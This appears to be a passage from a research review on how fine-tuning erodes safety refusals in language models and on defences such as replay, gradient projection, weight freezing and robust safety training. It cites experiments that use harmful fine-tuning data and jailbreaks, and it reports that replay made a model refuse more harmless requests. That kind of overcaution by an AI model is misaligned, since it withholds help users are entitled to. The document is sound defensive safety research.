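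Vishnubhotla and colleagues found results that fit a shortage of capacity better. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca, using LoRA. Only the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, gave more harmful answers on average afterward. Both 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before, and Qwen3 4B, which had been the least safe, improved. But Cao and colleagues, who measured compliance instead of harmfulness, found that every Alpaca run weakened refusals in seven models with at least 8 billion parameters.

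In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on deliberately harmful data made refusals collapse as badly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as in smaller models. This is a poor test of capacity because the data directly trains the model to comply, and a model with ample capacity would learn to do so too.

Ji and colleagues report that larger models return to their pretrained behaviour more readily, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scarce capacity made safety fragile. But this result has the same problem. The experiments trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, so larger models may have lost their safety faster because they learned the new behaviour faster. If so, a larger model could learn harmful behaviour faster and still be better at keeping its refusals during harmless training.

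### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model can gain storage without using more weights for each token. Many of its layers contain separate networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them to process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. If total storage protected safety, such a model should keep its refusals better than an ordinary model that uses the same number of weights per token.

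The available results suggest that spare experts offer limited protection. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) tracked three mixture-of-experts models during further training. Even with harmless data, the routers began to send harmful requests to different experts, and the models gave more harmful answers as this drift grew. The experts that support refusals might therefore remain intact but receive fewer harmful requests. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the experts may also change during training.

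Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was the eighth model Cao and colleagues tested, and the type of data mattered for it just as it did for the ordinary models. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *CapTrack* is also a mixture of experts. After training on legal material, its score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4%, while its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. So even a very large number of weights didn't prevent the multilingual decline.

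### Room for an update

LoRA rank controls the capacity of an update but does not change the capacity of the finished model. A rank-16 update has four times as many trainable weights as a rank-4 update, but merging either one leaves the model's weight matrix the same size.

Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning at higher ranks helped models learn more about law but also made them forget more of their general abilities. *SPQR* (2025) reports a similar trend for safety in image-generating models, where harmless fine-tuning did more damage as the rank rose from 4 to 8 to 16. If fine-tuning damaged old behaviour because the new task had too few weights to work with, a higher rank should have reduced the damage.

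A higher-rank update seems to have more ways to change what a model already does, but it may also let the weights move further. Thede and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed as they raised the rank, so their results don't separate these two effects. Comparing ranks after each model had learned the new task equally well could separate them. If the higher rank still caused more forgetting, the update's greater freedom would be a more likely cause than the amount learned.

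Safety training needs very little capacity. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), a rank-1 addition to the feed-forward layers was enough to give a 14-billion-parameter model the best results for both safety and reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that rank only slightly affected safety training, and that very high ranks could weaken its effect.

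At 3.6 bits per weight, a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could hold about 11 million bits, or less than 0.04% of what the whole model could store. A model of that size very likely has room for such an addition. But the addition works only because the model already has features for recognising harm, and those features also take up capacity.

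## Methods for keeping safety during later training

If a model has room for both its refusals and a new task, a better training method should teach the task without weakening the refusals. Researchers have tried to preserve refusals by keeping safety examples in the training data, restricting how the weights can change, making gentler updates, or making the original safety training more durable. Each method assumes something about why refusals weaken, so its results are evidence about the cause.

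### Replay

Replay mixes earlier safety data into the new fine-tuning data. In the simplest version, a developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's dataset and trains on everything together. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no loss on refusals, so nothing in it corrects a step that makes them less likely. With replay, such a step raises the loss on the next refusal example, and training on that example pushes the model back toward refusing.

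Dark experience replay also stores the score that the safe model gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning, it minimises

task loss + λ × average of (current scores − stored scores)²

where the average covers the stored safety examples and λ sets their weight. The scores carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they record how strongly the model preferred refusing to the alternatives.

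Alssum and colleagues compared this method with five others. They first safety-trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on school mathematics, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, or Python programming. For methods that needed safety examples, they supplied 250 or 500, equal to 5% of the task data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, followed by the score on the new task.

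| Method | Maths: unsafe | Maths: score | Reviews: unsafe | Reviews: score | Code: unsafe | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning (replay with brief unlearning steps) | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.2% | 87.3 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
| A-GEM (gradient projection) | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
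| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax (model merging) | 16.0% | 22.8 | 2.2% | 90.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

Both replay methods almost eliminated unsafe answers. Dark experience replay scored 2.8 points lower in mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of 14 of the 500 test questions. This gap could be chance, but all six methods scored below ordinary fine-tuning on this task, so they probably do reduce mathematics performance slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics damaged safety far more here than in most of the chat models that Cao and colleagues tested, perhaps because this model had received only brief safety training.

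Replay seems to need few stored safety examples. In a harder version of the mathematics test, where 10% of the customer's 5,000 examples were harmful, cutting the stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the share of unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Simple mixing can fail when the new data contains many harmful examples, because the two sets of data then train the model to respond in opposite ways to similar requests. Yi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful requests when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and to 37.5% when 25% was. Dark experience replay worked better in the tests by Alssum and colleagues, where 4.8% of answers were unsafe when 30% of the data was harmful.

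Replay can also make a model too cautious. After fine-tuning on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The second figure is low partly because ordinary fine-tuning left the model refusing almost nothing.

### Restricting individual weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. It minimises

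task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after safety training, and Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, which estimates how much safety depends on that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward θᵢ*, more strongly for weights that matter more to safety.

In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, 44.8% of answers were unsafe after training on mathematics with this method, and the method cut the programming score by more than half. It therefore restricted learning without reliably protecting refusals. A stronger penalty might have protected refusals better after mathematics training, but it would probably have lowered the programming score even further.

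One possible reason is that elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to each weight separately. Suppose safety depends only on the sum of two weights, a and b, so that changing them raises the safety loss by ½(Δa + Δb)². Raising both by 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.02, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.01 in both cases, so it understates the harm of the first change and discourages the second even though it is harmless.

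Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, address this problem by describing the weights in different coordinates. For each layer, they collect the activations h that enter it on safety examples and compute the directions along which those activations are largest. They use these directions as the columns of a matrix U and rewrite the layer's weight matrix W as W̃ = WU, so each entry of W̃ combines several original weights. They then freeze the entries of W̃ with the largest gradients on safety data and train the rest.

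They tested this on a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, with a harmfulness score averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| What they froze during fine-tuning | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4 |
| 10% of the entries in the new coordinates | 14.7 |

Freezing a tenth of the new entries protected safety better than freezing half of the original weights. Kim and colleagues report that the unfrozen entries had enough capacity to learn the new task.

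This partly answers Ponkshe and colleagues, who argue that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits because safety and useful learning share directions. The frozen entries may well serve other purposes too, but they can stay fixed if the model can learn the new task with the remaining entries. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) similarly splits the weights into components ranked by their relevance to safety, freezes the most relevant and uses the least relevant to initialise a LoRA adapter.

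A developer can also limit changes in the model's activations. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the final activations on the customer's own data, so it needs no stored safety examples. It kept unsafe answers below 5% on all three tasks in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues. This suggests that much of the damage to safety comes from changes that also affect how the model processes ordinary inputs. However, with mathematics data containing 20% harmful examples, 55.6% of answers were unsafe. *RefusalGuard* instead stabilises the parts of the activations that control refusal.

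### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes a training step only if it would make safety worse. In the method of Yi and colleagues, called SafeGrad, the training program computes the gradient g of the task loss and the gradient s of a safety loss at every step. If g · s is negative, it replaces g with

g′ = g − [(g · s) / (s · s)] s

which removes the part of g that opposes s. If g = (1, −1) and s = (0, 2), for example, then g′ = (1, 0). The program then adds s to the result, so SafeGrad also includes replay.

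Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on film reviews, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. On average, SafeGrad reduced the share of unsafe answers from 49.4% to 4.0%, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Simply mixing in safety examples left 22.8% of answers unsafe. Projection may not explain the whole difference, because SafeGrad's safety loss also trains the model to match the original model's full set of token probabilities.

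A-GEM is a cleaner test of whether the task and safety gradients conflict on harmless data, because it projects the task gradient without adding the safety gradient. If the two never conflicted on such data, A-GEM would give the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, but it cut unsafe answers after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.9%. The gradients must therefore conflict on some harmless data, at least in that model. Yi and colleagues found an average cosine near zero, but that average can include many steps with a negative value. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also found conflicts in a large fraction of steps, and its method randomly chooses which of the two gradients to correct.

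A-GEM coped less well with harmful data. With 10% harmful examples, unsafe answers rose to between 7% and 17%, depending on the task.

Springer and colleagues object that a fixed projection is only a "snapshot solution", because the sensitive directions can change as the weights move. Guo and colleagues found such a change. Extra safety training greatly reduced the curvature of the safety loss in their model, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised it again in the last layers. A projection based on directions measured before fine-tuning could miss this. The objection applies less to SafeGrad and A-GEM, which compute a new safety gradient at every step. Their results suggest that updating the projection often enough is feasible.

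### Staying close to the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use a fixed direction, d, found by subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. They penalise the part of an update ΔW that doesn't lie along d:

task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

C keeps the part of the update along d, so I − C keeps the rest. Yang and colleagues based this on measurements in three chat models, where they could move the weights between 13 and 67 times as far along d as along a direction learned from harmful data before safety failed. They call the region where the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin".

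AsFT worked well against harmful data. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to sort news articles on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, AsFT cut unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy by one point. With only harmless data, it cut them from 2.4% to 1.6%, a difference of a few answers. Ordinary fine-tuning did so little damage in that case that the test provides almost no evidence about benign forgetting.

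The results also don't show that the alignment direction is special. If d is a single direction, nearly every possible change lies outside it, so penalising changes outside d restrains almost all learning. A penalty on all movement away from the starting weights might work just as well. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along d, which didn't help, but that penalty restricts very little. The penalty on changes outside d also doesn't discourage moving backwards along d, towards the pretrained model, which has had no safety training.

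Ponkshe and colleagues' findings raise a similar doubt, because the main alignment directions in their models also amplified harmful learning. AsFT's success shows that restricting an update can protect refusals, but it doesn't show that Yang and colleagues have found where safety is stored.

### Merging and low-rank updates

A developer can also weaken an update after training. Model merging combines the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, often by moving only part of the way from one to the other. Thede and colleagues tried this with medium-sized models fine-tuned on legal instructions. The closer the merged model was to the fine-tuned one, the better it did on legal tasks and the more of its other abilities it lost. They found the same trade-off when they raised the LoRA rank. They conclude that such general limits on an update can't separate learning from forgetting.

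They measured average forgetting across many abilities, so a method could still protect refusals more efficiently than other abilities. But in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, the merging method left more unsafe answers than dark experience replay on every task and scored lower on reviews and code.

### Tuning for retention

Developers usually choose the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show that this choice can cause much of the forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, the use of software tools, and questions from the American bar exam. They measured retention as the average over nine older abilities, two of which were refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. They then chose the settings with the highest value of

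gain on the new task − loss on the older abilities

This rule chose a model that gained 34.6 points on chemistry, the new task, and lost 1.4 elsewhere. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have raised that score by another 2.2 points but increased the loss elsewhere by 7.1. In a separate test on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by about one point but preserved nine points of older ability. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* had already reported that better training settings reduce unsafe answers.

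Joshi and colleagues used several measures of how far the weights moved and found no clear difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. Lower learning rates therefore don't help simply by moving the weights less, and the researchers don't know why they help.

The older abilities declined mostly on tests where the model had to write an answer, including both safety tests, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the ability to produce a suitable answer is more fragile than the knowledge behind it.

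The bar exam was harder, and ordinary fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points when Joshi and colleagues limited losses elsewhere to three points. Self-distillation gained 18.5 points under the same limit. In this method, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which can also see the example answer, supplies the target probabilities for each token. The model was the same size in both cases, so it had the capacity for a larger gain than ordinary fine-tuning produced.

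They repeated the analysis with a 14-billion-parameter model. Poor settings still caused severe forgetting, and good ones still avoided most of it. They conclude that limited capacity alone doesn't explain catastrophic forgetting.

### Changing the training objective

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same task data with six different training objectives and measured how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded. The objectives gave similar results with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but diverged with several hundred thousand.

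After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, the model trained with odds ratio preference optimisation had the lowest jailbreak success rate, at 8.7%. This objective combines ordinary fine-tuning with a term that favours safe answers over unsafe ones. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model associates it with such requests. The model trained this way had an only slightly higher jailbreak success rate, at 9.3%, and learned much more mathematics, solving 73.5% of the problems compared with 60.0%.

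The averages over all amounts of training give less support to the paper's main conclusion. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that penalising departures from the original model's output limits vulnerability, but on mathematics this penalty had the highest average vulnerability, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three tasks, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Odds ratio optimisation also had an advantage because it trained on examples of unsafe answers to avoid, which makes it partly a form of replay.

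### Safety training that anticipates later updates

All these methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses them. If a company releases a model's weights, its customers may not use any of these methods. One way to make the original safety training last longer is to make the refusals more varied. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) propose another way, which is to reward a model for staying safe after its behaviour has shifted.

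Let π be the model in safety training, r the reward for an answer, and Q any model that later fine-tuning might produce. The objective is to choose π to maximise

min over Q of E_Q[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

E_Q[r] is Q's average reward. The KL divergence measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, and ρ limits how far Q can move from π. The β term keeps π close to π₀, the model before safety training. So training makes the worst result among models near π as good as possible, which doesn't require knowing the customer's data.

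Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that they don't have to search for the worst Q. For a suitable λ, they can replace its average reward with

−λ log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

which penalises occasional low rewards heavily. Suppose two models each average a reward of 0.9 on a harmful request. One earns 0.9 with every answer, while the other earns 1 with 90% of its answers and 0 with the rest. With λ = 0.2, the first model scores 0.9 and the second about 0.45. Later training can easily make the second model's bad answers more common, because it already gives them one time in ten. As λ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average.

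The researchers used their method to train robust versions of Mistral and Qwen chat models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. For comparison, they trained other versions with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that their method modifies. The two versions were about equally safe at first, but the robust ones refused more harmful requests after further training on Alpaca or school mathematics. Learning less doesn't explain the difference, because the robust Mistral model solved 56.2% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO version.

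That check matters because a model can seem safe by resisting all new learning. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering. The model fitted new data poorly at first, and its helpfulness score fell to about 0.1 after mathematics training.

The robust method's protection is not specific to safety, and the clearest figures come from mathematics. The researchers trained a model to solve harder mathematics problems, using either GRPO or the robust method, and both versions reached 73.0% accuracy. They then fine-tuned both on programming. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3% in the GRPO version but only to 64.5% in the robust one. Their programming scores were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

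The method assumes that later training changes the model's output only moderately, which may not hold for deliberately harmful training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful, the versions that stayed safest became slightly less helpful. Replaying 5% of the safety prompts with new answers during mathematics fine-tuning improved the robust model further, so durable initial training can't entirely replace replay.

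### Whether capacity was the limit

If a method preserves refusals without enlarging the network, and the network learns the new task about as well as it would have otherwise, the network had enough capacity for both. Replay and A-GEM come close to meeting this condition in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. The robust method did so for mathematics and programming, where two models with the same design learned to program equally well but forgot very different amounts. In these cases, a shortage of capacity probably wasn't the main cause of forgetting.

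A small drop in performance on the new task could still be a sign of limited capacity. If so, replay should reduce performance more in small models than in large ones. When Alssum and colleagues repeated the mathematics test, dark experience replay lowered the score by 1.6 points in Mistral-7B but raised it by 2.2 points in the smaller Gemma-2B. This is only weak evidence against a capacity limit, because the differences are small and the models come from different families.

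Other evidence suggests that size helps. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave models with 3 to 32 billion parameters ordinary GRPO safety training, then fine-tuned them on mathematics. The larger models kept more of their safety, perhaps because they had more spare capacity or because they had learned a more robust form of refusal. Researchers could separate these explanations by training models of several sizes with replay, requiring each to keep the same share of its refusals, and measuring how much performance each loses on the new task.
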